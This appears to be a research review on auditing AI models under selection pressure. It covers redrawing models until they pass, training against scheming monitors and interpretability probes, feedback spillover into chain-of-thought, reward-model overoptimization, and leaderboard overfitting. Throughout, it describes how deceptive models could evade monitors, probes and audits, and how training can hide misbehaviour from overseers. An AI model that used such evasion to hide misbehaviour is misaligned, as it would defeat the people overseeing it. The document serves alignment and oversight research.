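A reply to MacDermott points out that having a passing model close to every failing one doesn't determine whether training will hide misalignment. A one-unit penalty for failing changes little if the failing model already scores ten units better on the ordinary training objective, but it could move almost every failing model to its passing neighbour if the two score equally.

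### How far to trust the 50%

The 50% figure assumes that every attempt has an independent 10% chance of producing an aligned model. A commenter on MacDermott's post expected training ideas to succeed or fail together, because either alignment is fairly easy and many ideas work, or it is hard and almost none do.

In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. Redrawing eventually produces a pass either way, so the final model is aligned only 10% of the time. The number of failures becomes evidence of whether the ideas work. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned, but the chance falls to 10% if it passes after one failure and 1.2% after two.

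In a milder case, there is an even chance that 20% of ideas work or that none do. Redrawing then gives an aligned model 35% of the time, but a model that passes after ten failures is aligned only 19% of the time. Anyone reading a clean audit therefore needs to know how many models failed first, even though that number doesn't change the bits of selection.

MacDermott accepts that aligned models may be rarer than 10% and that audits may be weaker. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned from 1% to 2%. Several audits can make up for this if their errors are independent. With two audits as good as MacDermott's, passing both would raise the chance from 1% to 45%, but the developer would need about 56 attempts to find a model that passes both.

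Redrawing also makes the developer more likely to release a misaligned model. A developer who trains one model and releases it only if it passes releases a misaligned model 9% of the time and nothing 82% of the time. One who redraws until a model passes always releases a model, and it is misaligned half the time.

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* uses a similar calculation to decide when training against a monitor is worth the risk. It sorts models into aligned ones, weak schemers (deceptive models that the monitor catches) and strong schemers (deceptive models that it misses). If the shares are 30%, 60% and 10%, and training removes the weak schemers but changes nothing else, 75% of the remaining models are aligned and 25% are strong schemers. A commenter notes that restarting training after each detection has the same effect, provided the attempts are independent.

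Training can do better than this if it favours aligned models over strong schemers. Let R be the factor by which it raises the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers. Strong schemers become no more common than before only if

R ≥ 1 + P(weak schemer)/P(aligned)

In the example, R must be at least 3 to raise the ratio from 3:1 to 9:1, which keeps strong schemers at 10%. This threshold tends to be higher when the monitor catches more models. The post reports little evidence that training would reach a factor of 3, so it recommends against training in this case. It suggests estimating R by training against some monitors and testing with others, but a commenter doubts that anyone has enough unrelated monitors to do that.

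### Learning from failures

Redrawing without using earlier results wastes much of the information from a failed audit. The reply to MacDermott argues that a developer with a good audit and several attempts should use them to find out which training ideas are bad. Suppose one idea in ten always produces aligned models, the other nine never do, and the audit's errors are independent from model to model. If two models trained with the same idea both pass, the odds that the idea works rise from 1:9 to 9:1, so there is a 90% chance that the models are aligned.

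This is guided search, and it beats independent redraws if the errors are independent. If the audit has a blind spot that covers everything a particular idea produces, the second pass adds nothing. A developer who keeps adjusting a failed idea until it passes could easily end up in such a blind spot.

A developer may also be unable to afford many redraws. In the reply's hypothetical example, each training run costs $10 billion. With an 18% pass rate, a developer who can afford only three runs has a 55% chance that none will pass, and may then feel pressure to release a model that failed.

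The reply also objects that ordinary training objectives already contain proxies for alignment. Human ratings reward answers that look honest, for instance, and text from the internet may include demonstrations of the very test an auditor plans to use. The models a developer would have made without the audit are therefore already partly selected to pass it, and there is no reason to treat that starting point as ideal. What matters is how a change in training affects both terms on the right of Bayes' rule:

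odds of alignment after a pass = (pass rate of aligned models ÷ pass rate of misaligned models) × odds before

In MacDermott's example, redrawing gives even odds (9 × 1/9) that a passing model is aligned. If training on the audit makes every model pass, the ratio of pass rates falls to 1. Training then matches redrawing only if it also raises the aligned share to 50%, and beats redrawing if it raises the share further. According to the reply, a rise in the aligned share is most plausible early in training, when the model is too weak to fake the test and its values may still be easy to change. In MacDermott's example the share cannot rise, because training is assumed only to teach misaligned models to pass.

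### Where the scoring error lies

Wahi shows why the location of a scoring error matters by using a system with five possible outputs, so that every result can be exact. Two scorers rate the outputs, and each makes a different mistake.

| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Scorer A | Scorer B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
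| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Scorer A overrates two rare outputs, while scorer B overrates the most common output, which is also the worst. The next table shows how best-of-n sampling changes average true quality with each scorer.

| Draws | Selection with A | True quality with A | Selection with B | True quality with B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
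| 1 | 0 bits | 0.31 | 0 bits | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.20 bits | 0.48 | 0.24 bits | 0.18 |
| 8 | 1.60 bits | 0.68 | 0.97 bits | 0.003 |
| 64 | 4.26 bits | 0.35 | 1.00 bits | 0.00 |
| 256 | 6.01 bits | 0.18 | 1.00 bits | 0.00 |

With scorer A, the best of eight has more than twice the original quality, and quality declines only once selection starts to favour the rare bad outputs. With scorer B, quality falls from the start and is nearly gone after one bit of selection.

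Wahi also bounds how much selection can change a scorer's average error. If the errors span a range of M, moving the distribution by K nats changes the average error by at most M√(K/2). With two draws, the bound is 0.27 for both scorers, but the actual change is 0.23 for scorer B and 0.005 for scorer A. A developer who knew the divergence and the bound therefore couldn't tell the harmless case from the harmful one.

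A larger change in the probabilities can even reduce the error. Wahi's other example has three equally likely outputs, all worthless, and a scorer that gives the second one a score of 1. Changing the probabilities to 70%, 15% and 15% takes 0.40 bits and lowers the average score from 0.33 to 0.15. Changing them to 33%, 40% and 27% takes 0.02 bits and raises the average score to 0.40.

Restricting the optimizer doesn't reliably help either. As a simple stand-in for editing a prompt, Wahi tested a method that could shift probability in only one fixed pattern and only up to a limit. At that limit, true quality was 0.60 with scorer A, because the method couldn't concentrate on output e. With scorer B, true quality fell to 0.04, because the overrated output was already common.

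In an audit, the five outputs would correspond to kinds of model. Best-of-n draws are independent, so Wahi's example also shows that independence doesn't protect a developer who keeps the model with the highest graded score. MacDermott's 50% depends on a fixed pass mark, and choosing the best of more models in effect raises that mark. MacDermott acknowledges that developers usually try to get the highest validation score they can.

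### Whether to train on interpretability signals

Some researchers oppose ever training on these signals. In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the process that produced it or the technique they use to inspect that process, because they rely on that technique to detect misbehaviour and training on it teaches the model to defeat it. Mowshowitz calls the bits of optimization pressure that such a technique provides "precious". *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a survey of the debate, traces the argument to Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022 that optimizing against a detector of unaligned thoughts favours both aligned thoughts and unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

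Others think the risk depends on how easily a model could represent the same property in another way. If a trainer differentiates through a linear probe, for example, gradient descent can probably rotate the activations slightly away from the direction the probe measures without changing the behaviour. A signal based on something the model needs for its reasoning would be harder to evade, because hiding it would also make the model worse at its task. A developer who wants to train on a signal should therefore be able to explain why the signal would be harder to change than the misbehaviour it detects.

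The risk may be smaller when the probe only supplies a reward. Suppose a model cheats on 20 of 40 attempts and an accurate probe catches 19 of the cheats. If the trainer rewards only unflagged attempts, it reinforces 20 honest attempts and one cheat, so training mostly teaches honesty at first.

But cheating may also earn more reward. If undetected cheats always succeed and honest attempts succeed half the time, each round of selection doubles the ratio of undetected cheats to honest attempts. Undetected cheats would outnumber honest attempts after five rounds. A better probe that caught 99.9% of cheating would delay this to ten rounds but wouldn't prevent it. These estimates assume that the model repeats whatever worked and doesn't improve at honest work.

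Neel Nanda argues that all training applies pressure to some proxy for good behaviour, and sees no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs but not on internals. Nanda thinks whether developers should train on internals depends on facts that researchers haven't yet established. Bronson Schoen replies that the important thing is to keep a detector out of training. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before answering) and the internals. If the developer trains directly on the internals and the bad behaviour disappears, the model may have learned to hide it there too.

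Nanda answered that "internals" covers many techniques, and that a non-linear probe might still work after a linear one fails. Schoen also worried about the burden of proof, expecting companies to use any helpful method until someone shows that it causes concealment. This worry seems reasonable because a company that trains on its best detector may have no other way to detect the concealment.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger wants to use interpretability to monitor for misalignment during training and to set up feedback loops. Hubinger reasons that a more capable model gets better at acting aligned in a test, but not clearly better at avoiding thoughts about doing so.

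Feedback loops can apply very different amounts of pressure. A developer might add the detector to the training objective, adjust the training method until the detector stops firing, or work out why it fired and fix that cause. A commenter on Hubinger's post suggested training on almost none of the available techniques, using some to compare training methods, and reserving the best to detect failures of alignment. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* is more open to training, but favours having a judge describe the misbehaviour and then teaching the model the general principle it broke. It suggests that this is less likely to produce hidden misbehaviour than penalising each detected case.

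Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* treats a large amount of feedback as an advantage. A preference between two answers carries at most one bit, and an expert's written comment can carry far more, but ordinary training discards most of that information. In Goodfire's example, a model is trained on a text that does arithmetic in pirate speech. A sparse autoencoder can break the training update into labelled features, so the developer could keep the arithmetic and reject the pirate speech. Deleting the pirate directions from the update fails because the model learns the same thing another way. Goodfire says that other algorithms avoid this problem.

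The extra bits are dangerous only if they depend on the hidden part of the audit, because only those bits count toward the 2ᵇ limit on false passes. A long comment from an expert who has never seen the audit therefore doesn't weaken the guarantee, but a comment that draws on the audit's own feature readings could remove it entirely.

### Keeping a signal in reserve

Goodfire proposes training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. Tools used in training must use little compute because they run constantly, so sparse autoencoders would suit that role. A final test happens once and could use slower methods, such as AI agents that investigate the model at length. Goodfire concedes that the plan is hypothetical and that the tools may share assumptions about how models represent information, which would limit how different their errors can be.

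A reserved test is less useful if it shares errors with the audit used in training. Suppose training has made one audit useless and left 10% of models aligned. A clean result from a second audit as good as MacDermott's would raise the chance of alignment to 50% if that audit's false-clean rate remained 10%. If some of the tricks that fool the first audit also fool the second, and its false-clean rate rises to 30%, a clean result would raise the chance to only 25%.

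A developer can reduce this overlap by choosing how it uses a probe. Nanda is more comfortable with a probe that stays frozen during training, because the developer can probably fit a new one afterwards. Refitting the probe every 100 steps would push the model to avoid any representation that a probe could read, although Nanda suspects it would also make the training more effective. Goodfire goes further and runs its reward probe on a frozen copy of the model. The model in training then can't lower its score by rearranging its own activations, so it has to change what it writes.

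Training can still affect a signal that the developer never used. *Output supervision can obfuscate the CoT* calls this "feedback spillover" and describes two ways it can happen when a developer penalizes only a model's answers. The same parameters produce both the reasoning and the answer, so a change to one can carry over to the other. Safe-looking reasoning also makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces the reasoning along with the answer. The paper proposes using separate models for the reasoning and the answer, or removing the part of the update that rewards reasoning for leading to safe-looking answers.

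*Held-out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, from Aether Research, found signs of spillover between probes and text-reading monitors in one small model. It separates two kinds of failure. In evasion, bad behaviour looks less suspicious, but the monitor may still rank it as more suspicious than good behaviour. In degradation, the monitor loses some of its ability to distinguish bad behaviour from good.

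Suppose bad cases score three standard deviations above good ones on average, and the alarm threshold is halfway between, so the false-clean rate is 6.7%. If training lowers all scores by one standard deviation, the rate rises to 31%, but lowering the threshold by the same amount restores the rate to 6.7%. If training lowers only the bad cases' scores by that amount, the rate is 16% even with the threshold reset to the new halfway point. The developer needs confirmed good and bad cases from after training to know which change occurred.

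Checking a reserved signal several times during training would help a developer notice a gradual decline and stop. But each check also lets the developer adjust the training until the signal improves, and the signal is then no longer reserved. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that there are also many ways to put accidental pressure on properties a developer intended to hold out, so keeping an audit separate depends on the procedures that enforce the separation.

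## Controlled experiments on optimizing against an imperfect signal

How quickly a signal becomes less reliable under selection is partly an empirical question. To answer it, researchers need to know the true quality of every candidate and vary the amount of selection independently of the signal's quality. Most of the evidence comes from reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Like a probe, a reward model outputs a single number for each answer.

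### A large model in place of human judges

Collecting human ratings for hundreds of thousands of answers would cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They treated its score as the true quality of an answer and called it the "gold" score. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold and proxy scores as the KL divergence from the starting model grew.

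The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence in nats, these curves fit the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·ln d)

Here α mostly determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how soon it starts to fall. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimized further before the gold score fell. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or 8.5 bits of selection, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000, or 14.4 bits.

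The formulas suggest that stopping too early is safer than stopping too late. In best-of-n, a quarter of the KL at the peak gives 75% of the greatest possible gain, while four times the KL at the peak brings the gold score back to where it started. Missing the peak loses less of the gain in reinforcement learning, where a quarter of the KL at the peak gives 85% of the gain, and the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL at the peak.

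These are averages over many prompts, and the results for a single prompt can be quite different. The table shows the winning answers as n increased for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a proxy with 12 million parameters.

| n | Selection | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 bits | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
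| 10 | 2.0 bits | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | 3.5 bits | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | 5.2 bits | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | 10.1 bits | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | 13.4 bits | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer, "sponge", is selected at n = 10 and replaced at larger n. But the gold model scores "pothole" above "sponge", so "true quality" here is only a larger model's score. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup doesn't account for any gap between the gold labels and what people want.

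Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxies would only have slowed the gold score's rise, so its fall suggests that the proxies had errors of another kind. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimization produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better, which could be true in its training data but false for extremely long answers.

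Other parts of the experiment varied one factor at a time. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same 2,000 four times didn't. The size of the model being optimized mattered less than the researchers expected. With the same proxy, models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL. Adding a KL penalty to the reward worked like stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given KL, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

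Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same damage. A developer therefore can't apply a limit from a best-of-n experiment, say 5 bits, to a training run. The two methods look more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, but even then reinforcement learning reached a higher gold score before that score declined.

The same pattern appears in methods that train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments used in place of the gold score.

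### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found that more training data helped, but found no simple rule for how much. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias prove that useful selection grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, about a third of them on coding. A 4-billion-parameter language model generated 600 responses to each prompt. The researchers paired these off, and the gold model labeled the better response in each pair, giving 300,000 comparisons.

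The researchers trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, then tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. They ran best-of-N with each proxy at many values of N, up to 8,192 (8.01 nats, or 11.6 bits), and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached at any N.

This peak score closely followed a + b√(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are constants. With noiseless labels and best-of-N, the curve explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy, 98.9% for the middle one and 97.2% for the largest. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in M explained only 57.1%, but a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the results for that proxy don't show whether the square root belongs in the formula. For the two larger proxies, the formula with the square root fit better by a statistically significant margin.

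Under this rule, going from 600 comparisons to about 10,300 improves the peak score as much as going from 10,300 to 300,000.

Aouad and colleagues also tried noisy labels for the two smaller proxies. The labels disagreed with the gold model 33.6% of the time. On average, such a label carries about 0.08 bits of information on which response the gold model prefers, compared with one bit for a noiseless label. The formula still explained 95–96% of the variation, although a plain logarithm fit slightly better for the smallest proxy. These fits describe only the shape of the curve, so they don't show how much the noise reduced quality.

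The most useful result for a developer would be the KL at which the gold score peaks for each amount of data, because that is when to stop optimizing. Aouad and colleagues plot full curves for 600, 4,800, 38,400 and 300,000 comparisons, but they analyse the heights of the peaks and do not tabulate their positions. Their theory suggests that each eightfold increase in data raises the recommended KL budget by about 2.1 nats, or 3 bits, so the peak for the largest dataset might be about 9 bits above that for the smallest.

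The search ended at 11.6 bits. If the peaks move with the budget, the search reached the peak for 300,000 comparisons only if the peak for 600 comparisons comes before about 2.6 bits, or roughly the best of 15. If it comes later, the highest score the researchers could observe for the largest dataset is below the true peak.

Each added prompt came with 300 comparisons, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more varied prompts. The smallest dataset covers only two prompts. The ten proxies used for each fit also appear to be snapshots from a single pass through the data, so their errors probably aren't independent.

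The researchers also reweighted the same 8,192 responses exponentially, which is the optimal method under a KL penalty, and the fits were almost identical. But neither method trained the language model, so the rule remains untested under the kind of optimization that used the most KL in Gao and colleagues' experiment. The rule did hold even though the theorem assumes normally distributed gold scores and the scores for all four prompts the researchers examined were skewed towards low values.

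### Probe readings as rewards

Several groups have used probes to reward or penalize models for ordinary purposes, such as making them less sycophantic. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe to detect answers that pander to the user. They combined its score with an ordinary reward model's, giving more weight to the reward model, and picked the highest-scoring of N answers. This reduced sycophancy, and the probe also worked on a dataset it hadn't trained on. The result on the new dataset is reassuring about ordinary answers, but the unusual answers that win when N is large are a harder test of the probe.

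In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reduce hallucination in Gemma, a 12-billion-parameter language model. One pair of probes finds factual claims in the model's writing and estimates whether each is false. When a claim looks false, the model keeps, retracts or corrects it. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning uses those scores as rewards. These reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model during training.

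The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Most of this reduction came from correcting answers as the model wrote them, rather than from lasting changes to the model. Seeing the corrections inserted into its text made the model more careful later in the same answer, which accounted for 35 percentage points. The corrections themselves accounted for another 13. Without corrections, the trained model hallucinated only 10% less than the original. It made about as many factual claims as before (63.4 per answer, compared with 63.6), so it hadn't simply become vaguer.

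Prasad and colleagues also used the reward probes to select among corrections written by the original model. The share of successful corrections and retractions kept improving up to the best of 256, or 6.6 bits, with no sign of a peak. At that point, the probes did nearly 15 percentage points better than having Gemma grade its own corrections. Computing rewards with the probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for a stronger model with web search.

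The researchers tested both sets of probes on the trained model. The probes that flag false claims had played no part in the reward. Of the claims they flagged, 85% were false (a precision of 0.85), and they caught 56% of the false claims (a recall of 0.56). Without the same figures for the original model, it is hard to know whether training weakened them. The reward probes selected equally good corrections whether they read the trained model or the original one, though this test used a single training run. Prasad and colleagues say that more optimization might change the result.

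Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, used probes as the only signal for teaching models to be harmless or honest. In the harmlessness experiments, they compared fixed probes with probes they updated as the model changed. With fixed probes, the training penalty fell to zero, but an outside judge still rated the models as fairly harmful. With updated probes, harmfulness fell substantially. Both kinds of probe produced the same number of outputs, so width can't explain the difference.

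The better models still weren't always useful. Many answers to harmful requests were garbled, and one model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas.

The honesty experiments were cleaner. On a test that pressures a model to contradict what it believes, training with one linear probe per layer raised the honesty score from 0.47 to 0.63, and training with several per layer raised it to 0.75. The answers remained coherent. However, the researchers seem to have used the same 100 prompts to choose the best version of each model and to score it, which would make the scores somewhat too high. With 100 prompts, the standard error is about 0.05, so the improvement over the original model is convincing, but the advantage of several probes over one is less certain.

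Libon and colleagues then fitted new linear probes to the trained models and tested them on 250 held-out examples of each class. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad example scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. It was 0.98–0.99 for dishonesty and 0.85–0.90 for harmfulness, close to the values for the original models. This shows that the information was still available to a linear probe, but not that the original probes still worked, which matters to an auditor who has no new labelled examples.

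*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) rechecks for a property at five levels. An auditor can reuse the original probe, refit a linear probe, fit a non-linear one, read another layer or give the text to a different model. If the original probe fails but a refitted one works, the model still represents the property in a form an auditor can read.

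One experiment aimed to stop models from preferring an answer because it agrees with the user, while still allowing them to notice the agreement. It reduced sycophancy in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters without changing the training data or harming general abilities. A refitted linear probe could still detect the agreement afterwards. Across all the experiments, the original probe also stayed largely reliable when the trainer treated its score as a plain number and didn't differentiate through the probe.

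In experiments that rewarded models for going undetected, some probes that output a single number lost most of their detection power, while others lost almost none. The size of a probe's output therefore doesn't by itself predict how well the probe holds up against this kind of training.

A probe can also lose accuracy when nobody selects on it. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a study in which ordinary reinforcement learning changed the direction a linear probe had to read, but a refitted probe was as accurate as before. To find out whether selection caused an old probe's decline, an experimenter therefore needs a comparison model trained in the same way but without the probe.

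### What carries over from reward models

A reward model reads text, so it gives the same answer the same score however much the language model changes. A probe does the same only if it reads a frozen copy of the model. The reward model curves are therefore a better guide to Prasad and colleagues' reward probes, which read a frozen copy, than to a probe that reads the changing model.

The amounts of selection are also hard to transfer to audits, because no developer will train 8,192 large models the way an experiment can sample 8,192 responses to a prompt. Choosing the best of 16 models takes at most 2.65 bits, and at that level, selecting with most of the reward models was probably still improving the responses. The later part of the curve is more relevant to a developer who trains directly against an audit, since training can move a model much further than choosing among a few candidates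 can.

The threshold of 2,000 comparisons probably doesn't apply to probes, which matters because auditors rarely have that many confirmed cases of deception. Libon and colleagues fitted their harmfulness probes to 750 examples of each class and got useful signals, because a probe starts from features the model has already learned. Probes may also improve slowly with more data, but nobody has measured this.

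A peak in true quality may also occur with probes, but none of these studies plots true quality against KL far enough to find one. Prasad and colleagues found no decline over 6.6 bits, which is encouraging for that task but is little evidence about deception, where a capable model might work out how the audit operates and act to defeat it. Gao and colleagues say their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they expect their curves could stop holding for models that can.

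All of these experiments also rely on an imperfect judge. In Prasad and colleagues' study, the same outside model, Gemini, labelled the probes' training data and graded the results. The researchers checked many of its labels by hand, but any mistake Gemini makes consistently could still count as an improvement. An audit experiment would have the same problem if its "true" answers came from a detector that resembled the audit.

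### The missing three-way comparison

No published study appears to compare a probe, a feature inventory and a circuit-level account at matched KL. Libon and colleagues come closest. They compared one probe with several, but matched the models on general ability rather than KL. The KL penalty in their training measured changes on harmless requests, so it can't serve as a count of selection. Fel and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find misleading features in a model that reads chest X-rays, then trained the model not to rely on them. This shows that a feature inventory can guide training, but they didn't compare it with a probe or a circuit-level account.

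A good test would begin with a harmless property that people can check without looking inside the model, such as whether a factual claim is true. All three signals should use the same layers and be trained on the same labelled examples, since differences in layers or data might otherwise explain a difference between the signals. A fixed procedure would convert each feature list or circuit into an 8-bit score for the optimizer to rank responses by.

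Best-of-n would take the least work as a first stage, because all three signals can score the same responses. With 128 prompts and 256 responses to each, every signal would need 32,768 readings and could apply up to 6.6 bits of selection. An automated method would have to produce the circuits, since interpreting that many by hand would take too long. The experimenters should calculate the actual KL for each signal, allowing for ties.

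A second stage would train models on the signals and measure KL from a model trained on the same task without any audit signal. It should include a placebo, such as a probe fitted to shuffled labels, because an improvement alone doesn't prove that a signal contributed useful information. Mao and colleagues' coin-flip rewards, for example, improved a model's arithmetic. Comparisons should stay within one method, since best-of-n and reinforcement learning use KL very differently.

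The experimenters would also need to vary the signal's quality without changing its width. They could do this by adjusting a detector's threshold, which changes the rates of missed cases and false alarms but keeps the verdict at one bit. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) varies the share of lies a detector catches from 60% to 99% in this way. The validation set has to be large enough to set these rates reliably. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, had about 300 validation examples, and their detector already caught 50–60% of lies with no false alarms, so they couldn't reliably set a lower detection rate.

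Finally, each signal should run once with only its score going back to the optimizer and once with the full reading going to whoever designs the next training run. The pattern of results would then help to separate several explanations:

| Result | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| With scores only, all three signals reach peak true quality at the same KL | Width has little effect once feedback is equal |
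| Returning the full reading brings the peak earlier, most of all for circuits | The extra feedback does the damage |
| Signals with more relevant information peak later, whatever their type | Quality matters more than the form of the reading |
| All three signals pass the same bad responses | They share a blind spot, perhaps in the layers they read |

After training, people who haven't seen the audit scores should label fresh examples, and the experimenters should test both the original and refitted signals. Distinguishing a false-clean rate of 5% from 10% with reasonable confidence takes about 435 bad cases for each signal. Those cases should come from several training runs, because hundreds of responses from one model could all share the same quirk.

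## What repeated use of test sets and audits shows in practice

For years, researchers have selected image classifiers using the same few public test sets, keeping whatever changes raised the score. This risks adaptive overfitting, where a model scores better on the test set than on new data of the same kind because earlier scores guided the researchers' choices. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes "a lingering suspicion" that this had happened to the standard benchmarks. Several groups have since checked and found much less overfitting than theory allows.

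### How a leaderboard can limit feedback

The website Kaggle hosts machine learning competitions. Participants get the test questions without the answers and submit their predictions. Kaggle splits the answers at random into a public part, which determines leaderboard scores during the competition, and a private part, which decides the winner at the end.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on this kind of leaderboard. For a test with yes/no answers, the participant submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that got more than half right, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Each submission in the vote agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. Suppose the public part has 4,000 answers, each decided by a coin flip. By a rough calculation, 1,000 random submissions would raise the apparent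 accuracy from 50% to about 61%, while accuracy on the private part would stay at 50%. The participant needs only one bit from each score, which is whether it was above half.

The Ladder is a rule for deciding which scores a leaderboard releases. It compares each submission's error rate with the participant's previous best. If the new rate is lower by more than a fixed step η, the leaderboard shows it, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it shows the previous best again, so the participant learns nothing from small fluctuations.

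Blum and Hardt limit the feedback by counting how many bits it takes to write down everything a participant has seen. Only the changes need recording. The error rate lies between 0 and 1 and falls by about η or more each time, so there can be only about 1/η changes, and each needs a round number and a value. After t submissions the total is at most

(1/η + 2) × log₂(4t/η) bits

With a step of 5 percentage points and 1,000 submissions, the Ladder's total comes to 358 bits. An ordinary leaderboard that showed the exact score on 4,000 answers every time would return about 12 bits per submission, or 12,000 in all. Another 1,000 submissions would add 22 bits to the Ladder's total and 12,000 to the ordinary leaderboard's.

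The proof then uses the same counting argument as the 2ᵇ limit on false passes. Its guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. With 10,000 test examples, a step of 5 points and 1,000 submissions, the leaderboard is within about 16 points of the best true accuracy so far, with 99% probability. If the participant had fixed the 1,000 classifiers in advance, ordinary statistics would guarantee a margin of 2.5 points.

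The Ladder did much better in practice than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own step by requiring an improvement of at least one standard error over the previous best. They adapted the attack to use only the submissions that set a new best score, because the others give an attacker no information. The Ladder's error still stayed within what the luckiest random guess would produce, while the Kaggle-style leaderboard became strongly biased. A thousand random guesses set only seven or eight new records on average, and fewer if each must beat the previous best by a margin.

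Blum and Hardt also applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition on photo quality. A few places in the top ten changed, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The competition had little overfitting to begin with, so this test shows only that the Ladder does little harm to honest participants. The evidence that it helps comes from the simulated attack.

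The rule assumes that each participant has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A developer with several teams that each get their own results from the same audit would be similar to a participant with several accounts.

An auditor could adopt the Ladder by reporting a new score only when a model clearly beats the developer's previous best. But the Ladder doesn't estimate the quality of every submission, so a developer who gets the old score back knows only that the latest model isn't clearly better. The developer needs more information than that to decide whether to release the model.

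### New test images for old benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had used intensively for almost a decade. They took 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions. Then they tested models spanning ten years of research.

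Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The table shows an early or weak model and the best model for each dataset.

| Test set | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
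| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

This pattern doesn't fit overfitting. Later models had more opportunity to adapt to the test images, so overfitting should have shrunk their advantage on new ones. Instead, their advantage grew. Each percentage point of accuracy gained on the original images came with a gain of 1.11 points on the new ones for ImageNet and 1.69 for CIFAR-10. The order of the models hardly changed.

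Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. They asked crowd workers to pick the images that matched each label, then built three versions of the ImageNet test set with different pick rates. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original in the version with the lowest pick rate and 2.1 points above it in the version with the highest. So the pick rate used in data cleaning changed accuracy by about 14 points, even though all the labels were correct. But pick rate can't fully explain the drop, because workers picked images in the hardest version slightly more often than the original ImageNet images (73% against 71%), and accuracy still fell.

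The experiment also can't rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's score by about the same number of points. Detecting it would require a second test set drawn at random from the same pool as the first.

Recht and colleagues offer two reasons why the damage was so small, but found little evidence to choose between them. One is that researchers already behave somewhat like the Ladder algorithm. Blum and Hardt had also suggested that an analyst who only checks whether the latest model scores well above the previous best is in effect running the Ladder.

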